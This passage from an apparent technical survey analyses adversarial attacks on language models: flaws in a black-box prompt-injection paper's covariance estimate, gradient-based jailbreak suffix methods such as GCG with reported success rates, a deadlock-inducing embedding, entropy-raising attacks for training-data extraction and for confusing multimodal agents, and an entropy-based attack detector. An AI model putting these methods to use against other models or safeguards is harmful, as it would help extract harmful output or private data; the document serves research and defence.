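For example, three questions in two dimensions might have differences (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The average of their outer products has 5/3 and 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 elsewhere, and its inverse has 2/3 and 5/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. The table gives the resulting distances before and after the first difference is made ten times as long (own arithmetic).

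| Differences | First distance | Second distance | Third distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 2.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6 |
| (20, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 6 |

Moving one attack vector ten times as far from its question hardly raises its own distance, lowers the other two, and leaves the total at 3 × 2 = 6. Multiplying all three differences by ten would leave every distance unchanged.

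The identity also conflicts with the purpose of the estimate. Zhang and colleagues say they want an S for which every distance is at most 1, as the convex program requires, but with 768-dimensional embeddings the average distance after an update would be 768.

### Each round shrinks S

The next step resets every distance to 1. The algorithm factors S as LLᵀ and returns zᵢ = Ltᵢ + xᵢ, where tᵢ has length 1. The new difference is Ltᵢ, and its distance under the current S is tᵢᵀtᵢ = 1. The next covariance is therefore LTLᵀ, where T is the average of the products tᵢtᵢᵀ.

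An invertible S stays the same after a round only if T is the identity matrix, which has trace n. Each tᵢtᵢᵀ has trace 1, so T does too, and in two or more dimensions an invertible S therefore changes every round. The eigenvalues of T are zero or positive and add up to 1, so their product is at most (1/n)ⁿ. Each round therefore divides the determinant of S by at least nⁿ (own derivation).

Suppose four questions have the embeddings (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). Their mean is zero, and the first S is 4.5 times the identity. The convex program moves each attack vector from its question towards the origin by √4.5 = 2.12. The new S is 2.25 times the identity, and it halves in every later round. The stopping test succeeds when S changes by less than 0.2, which happens because S is close to zero. By then, the attack vectors are about 0.5 from the clean embeddings and point in exactly the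 same directions (own arithmetic).

The alternation could be read more favourably as choosing the attack vectors to raise the penalised function and S to lower it. After the S update, the function equals Nn + N ln det S, so the attack vectors can raise it only by increasing the determinant. The algorithm reduces the determinant in every round, so it does not optimise this objective either.

### Fewer questions than dimensions

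All of this assumes that S is invertible, but it can't be in the reported experiments. Zhang and colleagues use 300 questions from each dataset and 768-dimensional BERT embeddings. Each product dᵢdᵢᵀ has rank 1, so S has rank at most 300, and at most 299 in the first round, when the differences from the mean add up to zero. The differences therefore have no variance in at least 468 independent directions.

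The minimisation that produced the update then has no solution. S can shrink towards zero in the empty directions, which lowers ln det S without limit and adds nothing to the distances. The paper correctly proves that the function is convex in H, but a convex function need not have a minimum.

Any movement along an empty direction has infinite distance, so these directions are the best available in the original problem, but the convex program forbids them because it limits the distance to 1. The algorithm could still run with a suitable factor of the singular matrix, since it uses L and never S⁻¹. However, it could only move the attack vectors along combinations of the existing differences.

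The pseudo-inverse, which ignores the empty directions, is a common substitute for a missing inverse. Here it removes the little information the distances could carry. If D is the matrix whose columns are the N = 300 differences, then S = DDᵀ/N. When the differences are linearly independent, DᵀS⁺D = NI, where S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of S and I is the identity. Every question then has a distance of exactly 300, regardless of its attack vector (own derivation).

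The paper also gives the size of S as 300 × 300, but its vectors have 768 dimensions, so the average outer product should be 768 × 768. The software may have treated the 300 questions as the variables and the 768 coordinates as the observations. That would produce a matrix of similarities between questions, which can't be used to measure a distance between embeddings. Or the researchers may have shortened the embeddings to 300 numbers without mentioning it. Even then, the first S would be singular, with rank at most 299.

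### What the estimate contains

With enough questions S would be invertible, but it would still contain no information about the victim. The first S depends only on the questions and on BERT, the separate model that turns them into vectors. The algorithm then repeatedly calculates attack vectors from S and a new S from those vectors, so every S would be the same even if the victim answered every question at random.

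The estimate also depends on which questions share a batch. Adding geography questions to a set of mathematics problems would change S, and therefore the attack vector for every mathematics problem, even though the victim model answers each question separately.

Under the Gaussian assumption in the G2PIA paper, S is instead the spread of the victim's answers around the question, which the differences between attack vectors and questions do not measure. An attacker could estimate S by collecting answers y and averaging (y − x)(y − x)ᵀ, but an invertible estimate would need at least 768 answers, and the method would no longer be query-free.

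Weighting directions by S⁻¹ could even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one embedding direction encodes a question's topic, with variance 4 across the batch, and another encodes its style, with variance 1. Then S⁻¹ gives topic a weight of 1/4 and style a weight of 1. But if the victim's answers depend mostly on topic, F gives topic the larger weight. This could happen in a varied batch, because the questions may well differ most in the features that determine their answers.

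### Shrinkage

The easiest fix is to add a small constant γ to every diagonal entry of S. This technique, called shrinkage or damping, requires no queries and makes S invertible. But the 468 or more directions in which the differences don't vary would then have the largest weight in S⁻¹, 1/γ, which depends only on the attacker's choice of γ.

Shrinkage doesn't fix the alternation either. In the symmetric example, each round halves S and then adds γ times the identity, so S converges to 2γ times the identity (own arithmetic). The final covariance therefore depends only on γ, not on the original spread of the questions.

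### A surrogate's Fisher matrix

An attacker can also calculate F for a public model, called a surrogate, and hope that the victim is sensitive to similar changes. This takes the surrogate's weights and some computing time, but no queries to the victim. First derivatives of the surrogate are enough because, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out, the terms containing the network's second derivatives are zero at the clean input.

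Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, use this matrix to defend language models. They measure how strongly each part of a prompt influences an output, so that they can detect when untrusted text is controlling a decision. Calculating the matrix exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each number in the hidden vector, or 5,376 passes for the largest Gemma 4 model they test. They instead multiply the matrix by a few random vectors, which takes one forward and one backward pass per vector. Their measure of influence is the trace of F, which they estimate by averaging vᵀFv over random vectors v whose covariance is the identity.

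In one example from Štorek and colleagues, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant. The method attributes 82 bits of influence to this instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria, and 16 to the remaining text. They report that scores from a surrogate also identify influential text for larger models and other model families, even when the surrogate is 200 times smaller.

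This is encouraging for the surrogate approach, but the trace adds up the effects of all directions, and an attacker needs the direction with the largest effect. The most influential sentence could be the same for two models even if the most effective way to change it differs. An attacker could use the same matrix products to find the surrogate's direction with the largest effect by power iteration, but the reported transfer concerns only the influence scores.

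A surrogate could also supply one matrix for a whole batch, as the Target-driven Attack problem requires. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) averages Fisher matrices over many beginnings of a model's replies to penalise steering vectors that change the output too much. An attacker could average over questions instead. A direction that matters for only one of 300 questions would then have 1/300 of its proper weight, so a separate matrix for each question would be better where practical.

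### Estimates from returned probabilities

The third option is to query the victim and estimate F from the probabilities it returns. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does this for image classifiers. At each step, the attack queries the classifier with the current image and 40 copies, each altered in a random direction. It estimates g, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct class, from how that log-probability changes between the current image and the copies. It uses ggᵀ + 0.01I as the Fisher matrix and chooses the next step by multiplying the gradient of the attack loss by the inverse of this matrix. The same 41 queries provide both gradients, so the Fisher estimate needs no extra queries.

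The table compares their method, ZO-NGD, with NES-PGD, which also estimates gradients from queries but does not use a Fisher matrix. The averages cover only successful attacks.

| Images | NES-PGD: average queries | ZO-NGD: average queries | NES-PGD: success rate | ZO-NGD: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,243 | 523 | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 417 | 131 | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| ImageNet | 1,325 | 582 | 94.6% | 97% |

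They also tested a surrogate attack, which succeeded 82% of the time on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the lower rates to differences between the surrogate and the victim. Even this attack required the victim's outputs, because they trained the surrogate on images that the victim had labelled.

The results show that the estimate is useful but do not establish that it is accurate. F averages over all classes, whereas ggᵀ uses only the correct one, and g is close to zero when the model is confident. In the sigmoid model at x = 6, where the probability is 0.998, ggᵀ is about 400 times smaller than F by my calculation.

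A further difficulty with language models is that a text service accepts text, not embeddings, whereas an attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly and submit the result. Each query therefore tests only a direction that some rewording produces. Even if the service accepted embeddings, measuring all 768 directions separately would take 769 queries per question, or 230,700 for 300 questions (own arithmetic).

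If the service returns the full next-token distribution, an estimate of F would help only to predict the effect of rewordings the attacker has not yet tried. If the service returns only text, the attacker first has to estimate the probabilities from repeated replies, which multiplies the number of queries. ZO-NGD's experiments cover only images, and GIF calculates its matrix from a model's weights, so neither estimates F from a language model's responses.

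## Gradients over embeddings and the return to text

An attacker who has the victim's weights doesn't need an estimated covariance, because they can follow the gradient of the KL divergence itself. But the vectors they end up with usually don't correspond to any text, so they have to look for tokens with a similar effect. The attack can lose most of its strength at this step. A black-box attacker has the same problem with the vector they compute for a whole text, and can't test the result on the victim.

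### The gradient and the ascent step

Let eᵢ be the embedding at position i of the prompt, p the clean next-token distribution, and q the distribution that follows the altered embeddings. If the altered embeddings produce the logits z, then

KL(p||q) = Σ p(v) ln p(v) − Σ p(v)z(v) + ln Σ exp(z(u)).

The derivative with respect to z(v) is q(v) − p(v), which explains the gradient Jᵀ(q − p) given earlier. With Jᵢ for the part of the Jacobian J that belongs to eᵢ, the gradient at position i is

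gᵢ = Jᵢᵀ(q − p).

One backward pass gives this gradient for every position. In the four-token example, with p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) and q = (0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10), the difference q − p is (−0.60, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05). With a further step, the attacker therefore tries to lower the logit of A and raise the others, B's the most. For a whole reply, the attacker samples replies to the clean prompt and sums the gradients over every position in every reply.

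The attacker adds a change dᵢ to each embedding and repeats two operations:

dᵢ ← dᵢ + αgᵢ, and then, if ‖dᵢ‖ is greater than r, dᵢ ← r dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖.

The second operation projects the change onto a norm ball, the set of changes of length at most r. The search must start from a small random change because the gradient is zero at the clean prompt. A common variant uses only the sign of each entry of gᵢ and clips each entry of dᵢ to between −r and r.

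Most studies of language models use these optimisers with a targeted loss. For a chosen token, the gradient of that loss is Jᵢᵀ(q − δ), where δ is the point mass on the token. As the attack succeeds, q approaches δ and the gradient shrinks towards zero. When an attacker maximises the divergence instead, the corresponding term, q − p, doesn't shrink like this. Once A has almost no probability left, its entry in q − p is still −0.70, so the search still has a gradient to follow after the answer has changed. The studies below are therefore evidence about how well an optimiser finds tokens, but not about whether maximising the divergence changes answers.

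### Why the result is not a token

The vocabulary is a finite set of points in an embedding space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a gradient step need not end at one of them. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, compares embeddings and tokens by how many bits an attacker controls. If an embedding has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, an attacker who can set them freely controls 8,192 bits per position, while one who must choose from about 50,000 tokens controls fewer than 16.

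Restricting the perturbation to a norm ball makes it harder to return to text. Let r be the ball's radius and D the distance from a clean token to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. If r is less than D/2, every vector in the ball is closer to the clean token than to any other, so rounding to the nearest token restores the clean prompt (own derivation). Rounding therefore removes the small changes for which the quadratic approximation is most accurate.

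### Three ways back to tokens

| Method | Input | Step | Output | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-token projection | Optimised vectors | Replace each vector with the closest token embedding | One token per position | The closest token may have a different effect |
| Optimisation over token probabilities | A probability for every token at every position | Move probability towards the tokens with the best slopes | The most probable token at each position | The model may respond to a blend of tokens but to none of them alone |
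| Swap scoring | A prompt made of real tokens | Score every single-token swap with the gradient, then run the model on the best ones | The tested prompt with the best exact value | The score treats a jump between two tokens as a small step |

Nearest-token projection can leave the attacker worse off than before the step. Suppose a prompt has one token with a two-dimensional embedding (a, b), and the model chooses between a right and a wrong answer. The log-odds of the right answer are 2 − 4a − 0.2b, so a unit change in a shifts them twenty times as much as a unit change in b. The clean token is at (0, 0), where the right answer has a probability of 0.88. The search has reached another token at (0.5, 0), where the probability is 0.50 and the divergence is 0.328 nats. The gradient of the divergence there is (1.52, 0.08).

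A sign step of 0.5 in each coordinate gives the free vector (1, 0.5), where the divergence is 1.60 nats. The table shows the tokens the attacker could return to (own arithmetic).

| Token | Embedding | Distance from free vector | Swap score | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.244 |
| Current | (0.5, 0) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.328 |
| Far | (1.2, −0.3) | 0.82 | 1.04 | 2.11 |
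| Clean | (0, 0) | 1.12 | −0.76 | 0 |

Projecting the free vector onto the nearer token lowers the divergence from 0.328 to 0.244 nats, whereas the farther token would have raised it to 2.11 nats. Projection selects the nearer token because Euclidean distance weights both coordinates equally, although the second barely affects the model's output.

The sign step contributes to the failure. A plain gradient step of the same length would end at (1.21, 0.04), where the far token is the closest. In general, if a different token is nearest after one plain step from a token, it lies in an uphill direction from the original token, so rounding to it can't lower the objective to first order (own derivation). This guarantee doesn't cover sign steps, several steps in a row, or Adam, an optimiser that rescales every coordinate and that most of the studies below use.

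An attacker can optimise token probabilities instead of unconstrained embedding vectors. Each position has a row of probabilities, one per token, and the model receives the average of the token embeddings weighted by that row. If w(v) is the embedding of token v and gᵢ is the gradient of the objective with respect to the input vector at position i, the slope with respect to that token's probability is w(v)ᵀgᵢ. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) multiply each probability by the exponential of −η times its slope, where η is the step size, then divide the row by its total. They minimise a targeted loss, so an attacker maximising the divergence would use +η instead. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, slopes of 0, 1 and 2, and η = 0.5, one such step gives 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35, making the third token the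 most probable (own arithmetic).

After every step, the method takes the most probable token at each position, computes the exact loss of that prompt, and keeps the best prompt so far. This check matters because a row with half its probability on each of two tokens gives the model the midpoint of their embeddings, which may have an effect that neither token has. Biswas and colleagues prove that a plain version of their method converges, but only for smooth models and not for the Adam variant used in their experiments. The proof also concerns the loss of the blended embeddings, so it doesn't limit the error from replacing them with single tokens.

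To make the blends more like single tokens, they add two terms to the loss. One is a KL divergence between the row and its most probable token, which equals minus the logarithm of the largest probability, up to a constant. The other subtracts the row's entropy. Both terms concern the choice of tokens, not the victim's output, so this KL divergence is unrelated to the one that the attack papers maximise. The KL term sharpens the row, but the entropy term as written smooths it, because minimising the loss raises the entropy.

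*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the same work, describes the entropy term as smoothing in one place and credits both terms with sharpening in another. Its test uses both terms together, and the largest probabilities rise. The two terms have equal weight, and their sum is the same for a row with all its probability on one token as for a perfectly even row. With 32,000 tokens, the sum is lowest when one token has a probability of about 0.12 and the others share the rest evenly (own arithmetic). That would explain a rise from a nearly even start, but a fully sharp row would have to come from the targeted loss or from an entropy term with the opposite sign in the code.

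**Swap scoring** keeps the prompt as real tokens throughout. The score for replacing the token at position i with v is (w(v) − eᵢ)ᵀgᵢ, the first-order estimate of how much the objective would change. For a given position, the score differs from the slope in the previous method only by a constant, so at a real prompt both methods rank the tokens in the same order. In the two-dimensional example, the score correctly picks the far token, though it predicts a divergence of 1.37 nats instead of 2.11. For a return to the clean token, it predicts −0.43 nats, which is impossible because a KL divergence can't be negative.

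Such errors are why the exact evaluation follows. The best-known method of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). As Biswas and colleagues configured it, GCG shortlists 256 tokens for each of 20 positions and runs the model on 512 of the resulting prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that is less than 0.1% of all single swaps (own arithmetic), but these runs make GCG much slower than the other methods they tested.

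When an attacker maximises the divergence, every swap has a score of zero at the clean prompt. The attacker therefore has to begin with a random swap or rank the first swaps by ½(w(v) − eᵢ)ᵀF(w(v) − eᵢ), where F is the Fisher matrix for that position.

### How the three compare

Biswas and colleagues compared the methods on five open chat models. Each method added 20 tokens to a harmful request to try to make the model comply, and two automated judges decided whether it had. The table gives the share of 200 requests that succeeded. The method in the second column also works on token probabilities, but it takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects back to valid probabilities. Its code wasn't public, so Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version.

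| Victim | Free vectors, then nearest token | Projected gradient descent | Swap scoring (GCG) | Exponentiated gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 6.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna | 19.0% | 29.5% | 25.5% | 31.5% |
| Mistral | 30.0% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 60.0% |
| Falcon | 19.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| MPT | 20.5% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 45.5% |

Rounding free vectors at the end did worst on every model. Its success rates may overstate its effect, because the comparison omits the requests without added tokens, and some models might have complied with those anyway. The difference between the last two columns is less certain, because on Falcon and MPT it is six and five requests out of 200, respectively.

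A low targeted loss also doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Exponentiated gradient descent brought the median loss close to zero within 200 steps on every model, but only 20.5% of the attacks on Llama 2 worked. Either converting the blend to tokens weakened the attack, or a model can begin with the target words and still not give a harmful answer. On Vicuna, a single suffix optimised for 50 requests at once succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 31.5% for suffixes optimised for each request, so the separate searches can't have found the most effective suffixes.

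### Measurements of the gap

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the two black-box papers, examines the rounding step in detail. The group trained a single vector that, when placed before a problem, makes a reasoning model keep reconsidering and never finish. The training objective is targeted, since it raises the probability of words such as "Wait" at the end of each sentence. With the vector, an 8-billion-parameter model reached the 4,000-token limit on all 50 GSM8K problems tested, compared with 2% without it.

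When they replaced the vector with its nearest token, the attack loss typically went back to its level before training. They tried several remedies:

- They trained two vectors from different random starts and tested points on the line between them. The loss was low near both ends, but after projection it was high along the whole line.
- They added random noise during training, so that the vector would tolerate larger errors. Training still converged with noise of up to ten times the standard deviation of the model's own embeddings, but the projected token still failed.
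- They projected the vector onto a token every 300 steps and then resumed training. The loss jumped at each projection, and the jumps didn't shrink over time.
- They measured nearness in other ways, including cosine similarity, without success.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the projection error is often larger than the error the attack can tolerate. The noise experiment supports this less than it appears to, because a vector can tolerate a lot of noise but very little rounding. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate has a total length of about 12.8 in 4,096 dimensions, but it moves the vector by only about 0.2 along any one direction (own arithmetic). Rounding can move it much further along the direction the attack depends on.

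Another possible explanation is that no single token has the desired effect, in which case no method of rounding could have found one. In the tests with interpolation, noise and repeated projection, the attack had only one position, so the researchers could have settled this by trying every token in the vocabulary. They instead replaced an existing token's entry in the model's embedding table with the vector. That works, but it is a different kind of attack, because the attacker has to alter the model and distribute it.

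Fort's earlier experiments measured how much control an attacker loses when restricted to tokens. He first let the attacker change the vectors just after the embedding layer by any amount to make a model produce a random string of tokens. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, the vector at one position could determine about 24 output tokens. When the attacker had to replace tokens instead, determining one output token took about 8 input tokens, so each position had roughly 200 times less influence (own arithmetic).

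Fort attributes this to the number of bits the attacker controls. By that reasoning the ratio should have been about 500, so tokens did somewhat better than predicted. They might have done even better with a stronger search, because his method chose the tokens one position at a time and never revisited a choice. The exact ratio is unlikely to hold for current models or for untargeted attacks, which need much less control. Fort also points out that some systems pass images or retrieved documents to the language model as vectors. An attacker who controls those vectors doesn't have to convert them back to text.

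### Which distributions a prompt can produce

Even a perfect optimiser can only reach distributions that some prompt produces. Wang and colleagues showed some of these limits by searching for prompts that match a given distribution. They used five-token prompts and minimised the KL divergence from the target to the model's output, both by optimising free vectors and by swapping tokens. The gradient has the same form as above, with the target in place of p, but the search steps downhill instead of uphill.

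Free vectors generally came closer to the target than tokens did, and prompts that mixed the two improved as more positions became free. The results depended heavily on the random start. For the difficult moderate-entropy targets, the best free vectors tended to produce distributions with higher entropy than the target. Untrained networks had the same difficulty, so training isn't the cause. Wang and colleagues suspect the transformer design or the softmax.

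Target distributions were easier to match than others of the same entropy if one or a few tokens had far more probability than the rest, or if a language model had produced the distribution. Model-produced targets stayed easier even when the researchers shuffled the probabilities among the tokens or took the distribution from a different model.

These results are fairly encouraging for an attacker who maximises the divergence, because the attacker doesn't need any particular distribution, only one that gives the clean answer very little probability. A distribution that puts almost all its probability on a wrong token meets that requirement and has low entropy, and low-entropy targets were easy to approach. But the prompts in these experiments didn't have to contain a question or make sense. An attack prompt that must preserve the question can produce far fewer distributions, and the experiments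 don't show how many.

### Choosing among candidate sentences

The attacks in the two black-box papers must convert a text embedding back into text. No exact inverse exists, so they generate candidate texts and use BERT embeddings to select one. In the Target-driven Attack paper, Zhang and colleagues select the candidate closest to the vector z* that their algorithm computed. One version of the attack generates candidates by enumerating all combinations of synonyms for the first subject, verb and object of the text. The other has an assistant model write misleading sentences, based on an existing collection of jailbreak templates, and puts each one in front of the original question.

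This is nearest-token projection with whole texts in place of tokens, except that the set of candidates is much smaller. A candidate c is closer to z* than another candidate c' exactly when

2(c' − c)ᵀz* < ‖c'‖² − ‖c‖².

So z* affects the choice only through its dot products with the differences between candidates. With three options for each of the three words, there are 27 candidates and at most 26 independent differences. In a 768-dimensional space, z* could then move any distance in at least 742 independent directions without changing the selected text (own derivation).

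The remaining directions may not matter much either if the candidates lie close together, as texts that differ by a few synonyms probably do. The table adds three nearby candidates to the earlier example, which has a clean embedding of (3, 2), and gives their distances from three target vectors (own arithmetic). Two of the targets are the convex program's solutions for the two covariance matrices. The third is the exact solution of the sphere problem for the first matrix, which points roughly the opposite way.

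| Candidate | From (1.27, 1.49), program with S = diag(4, 1) | From (2.20, 0.81), program with S = diag(1, 4) | From (−0.27, −0.96), exact solution with S = diag(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.9, 2.1) | 1.74 | 1.47 | 4.41 |
| (3.1, 2.0) | 1.90 | 1.49 | 4.49 |
| (2.8, 1.8) | 1.56 | 1.16 | 4.13 |

All three targets select the third candidate. Even the zero vector would, since all these points lie on the same side of the candidates. The choice of covariance, the faulty projection and the reversed inequality therefore don't affect the text that the victim receives. Under the Gaussian assumption with the first covariance, the selected candidate also has a divergence of only 0.025 nats, compared with 0.5 for the program's solution and 5.7 for the exact one.

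In the version with misleading sentences, every candidate contains the whole original question, which may also keep the candidates' embeddings close together. Each candidate is misleading by design, so an attack could succeed with any of them. In that case, the templates and the assistant model may account for most of the attack's success.

For G2PIA, Zhang and colleagues use the fixed cosine instead of a target vector. The rule's effect depends on what the assistant model tends to write. It makes little difference if nine in ten of the model's sentences would pass, but it selects strongly if only one in a hundred would. Even then, it selects only for a certain similarity to the question.

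The successful white-box methods all run the victim model on the actual tokens before choosing a prompt. A query-free attacker can't do this, so they won't notice errors introduced by converting embeddings back to text. The alternative is to optimise a prompt on a public model and transfer it to the victim. Biswas and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama 2 that succeeded on 21% of requests to GPT-3.5, but they report limited success on GPT-4o-mini and several Claude models.

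A simple experiment would measure what the computed vector adds to the black-box attacks. The researchers could generate the same candidates, pick one at random instead of the closest, and compare the success rates.

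## Other reference distributions: uniform, and a second model

Some researchers compare the model's output with the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and others compare it with the distribution of a second model, instead of using the clean distribution. The reference determines what a successful search produces, because a prompt can move a model far from its clean answer or make it very uncertain without doing both.

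### Entropy as closeness to uniform

Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and q the distribution that follows the attack prompt. The uniform distribution u gives each token a probability of 1/V, so

KL(q||u) = Σ q(v) ln(V q(v)) = ln V − H(q).

Raising the entropy H(q) by one nat therefore lowers q's divergence from the uniform distribution by one nat. An attacker who maximises entropy is minimising a divergence, as in a targeted attack, but the target is the uniform distribution instead of a chosen answer. Entropy cannot exceed ln V, which is about 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of V = 32,000 tokens.

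The clean distribution does not appear in this formula, so the attacker doesn't need to know the clean answer. The search can also start at the clean prompt, where the KL divergence from the clean distribution has zero gradient. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the logit of token v is −q(v)(ln q(v) + H(q)). In the example, its values at the clean prompt are −0.36 for A, 0.15 for B, and 0.11 each for C and D (own arithmetic).

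The table compares the clean distribution with two others (own arithmetic).

| Distribution over A, B, C, D | Entropy | KL from clean | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 (clean) | 0.871 | 0 | A |
| 0.34, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 | 1.366 | 0.338 | A |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 2.819 | B |

The entropy in the second row is close to the maximum of 1.386, but a model that always picks the most probable token still answers A. In the third row, the model confidently gives a wrong answer, and its entropy is lower than on the clean prompt. An attacker who maximises entropy would avoid this distribution, even though most attackers want it.

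Entropy is a better guide for a model that samples its tokens at random, because the original token has little probability left when entropy is near its maximum. But the entropy has to be very high. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the original token can keep a probability of 0.58 at an entropy of just over 5 nats, about half the maximum, if the rest is spread evenly over the other tokens (own arithmetic).

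### Two attacks that raise entropy

In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) raise the entropy of a model's predictions to make it reproduce text from its training data. They started from the older "divergence attack", which prompts a model to repeat one word forever. When they gave Llama 2 (70B) 500 such prompts, it stopped repeating the word in 78% of cases, but usually produced something meaningless. In the rare cases where it recited memorised text, a run of high-entropy predictions came first. They therefore searched for short token sequences that produce such a run.

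For a sequence of L tokens, they maximise

(1/L) Σ H_t,

where H_t is the entropy of the model's prediction for position t, given the tokens before it. They also tested a variant that maximises only the entropy after the whole sequence. As printed, the two objectives have no term in common. The average ends with the prediction for the last token of the sequence, so it leaves out the distribution from which the model picks the first token of its reply. The variant measures only that distribution.

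Both versions use a form of swap scoring. Ko and colleagues generated 500 replies per method and counted a reply as a success if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that exactly matched a document in open training datasets. The table gives the success rates for three models without safety training.

| Input | Llama 1 (65B) | Llama 2 (70B) | OLMo (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
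| High entropy, averaged over positions | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |
| High entropy at the last position only | 16.4% | 18.4% | 2.4% |

Optimised sequences did better than random tokens on all three models. Part of the gap could come from the starting sequences for the optimisation, which varied in length and source. Averaging was clearly better on OLMo and somewhat better on Llama 2. Ko and colleagues also counted near matches, but one of their Llama 2 figures for the last-position variant must be wrong. They report 28.8% when they allow up to five mismatched tokens and only 22.6% when they allow up to ten, but the second figure can't be lower because it includes every match counted in the first.

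On Llama 2-Chat (70B), which has safety training, high-entropy sequences and random tokens both succeeded only 1.2% of the time. Ko and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on questions paired with the wrong answers, which raised the rates to 3.0% and 2.4% respectively. These two rates differ by only three replies out of 500, so the fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement.

They argue that high entropy is necessary for this kind of leak, though not sufficient. Their measurements show only that entropy was higher on average before memorised passages. In replies to random tokens, it averaged 6.64 bits (4.60 nats) over the five tokens before a memorised passage, compared with 6.10 bits over the first five tokens of replies without one. For an earlier attack that fine-tunes the model, the figures were 7.21 and 3.81 bits. These averages don't rule out memorised text after low-entropy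 predictions. They also come from different positions in the reply, and entropy may depend on position.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, apply the objective to multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. They alter the pixels of a website screenshot but not the written prompt, a request to describe the image. The altered image needs no conversion back into tokens. One intended use is to stop AI agents from operating a website.

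The attack optimises images to maximise the entropy of the reply's first token, averaged over four open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The entropy is computed from only the 50 largest logits, which lowers its maximum to ln 50 ≈ 3.91 nats. The optimisation was unstable with the full vocabulary, and the images were less effective on other models when only five logits were used.

They measure the effect by dividing the entropy for the altered image by the higher of the entropies for the clean screenshot and for one with random noise. The table gives the average ratio when each pixel could take any value. In the held-out test, they optimised the image on two models from one family and measured its effect on a model from another family.

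| Learning rate | Models used in the optimisation | Held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.27 | 1.65 |
| 0.05 | 4.84 | 1.38 |
| 0.005 | 5.08 | 1.14 |

The setting that worked best on the models used in the optimisation worked worst on the held-out models. An attacker who tunes the search on public models could therefore make transfer worse. The clean entropies were below 0.6, so even the largest held-out ratio, 1.65, usually means an entropy of about 1 at most (own arithmetic), far below the ceiling.

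With changes too small to see, the best average ratio was 2.30 on the models used in the optimisation and 1.13 on held-out models. When the researchers changed only a square covering about 9% of the screenshot, without limiting how much each pixel could change, the ratio reached 3.05 on the models used in the optimisation.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki also submitted images to commercial systems. With unrestricted changes, GPT-5.1, o3, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro each described a scene unrelated to the screenshot in at least one setting. Grok 4 refused to answer, and Gemini 3.0 identified the image as noise. With invisible changes, the systems described the website correctly. The attack's successes are hard to interpret because an image with unrestricted changes may no longer show the website. A fairer test would compare the attack with ordinary random noise, but they report this comparison only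 for entropy on the open models.

High entropy also did not always make the output incoherent. On the open models, the highest entropies usually came with endless repetition, while smaller increases came with confident descriptions of things that weren't there. The objective covers only the first token, so entropy can be high there and low on later tokens.

### A detector that follows entropy along the prompt

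Defenders can also use entropy. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, May 2026) presents a detector that looks for a lasting rise in next-token entropy while the model reads a prompt. The detector needs no training, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

The operator's fixed instructions, which come before the user's text, provide the baseline. The detector takes the median entropy over these instructions and a measure of spread around it. It then converts the entropy at each user token into a score Z, the distance from the median in units of that spread. A running total W adds up the scores but never falls below zero:

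W ← max(0, W + Z).

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the tokens of an ordinary request score 1.5, −1.0, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.6. W is then 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. If the next four tokens score 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.3, W rises to 4.1 and triggers the alarm. All four scores are below the 1.5 in the ordinary request, but together they show a lasting change. The detector places the start of the attack text just after the last point where W was zero.

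The main test used 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 harmless ones on each of six open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts that were about as improbable overall as the attacks, so that a simple filter for improbable text would fail. They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. On this balanced set, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67. Their detector scored 0.77 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best alternative, which looks for short stretches of improbable text. The advantage was 0.08 on Llama 2 (7B) and almost zero on Vicuna (7B).

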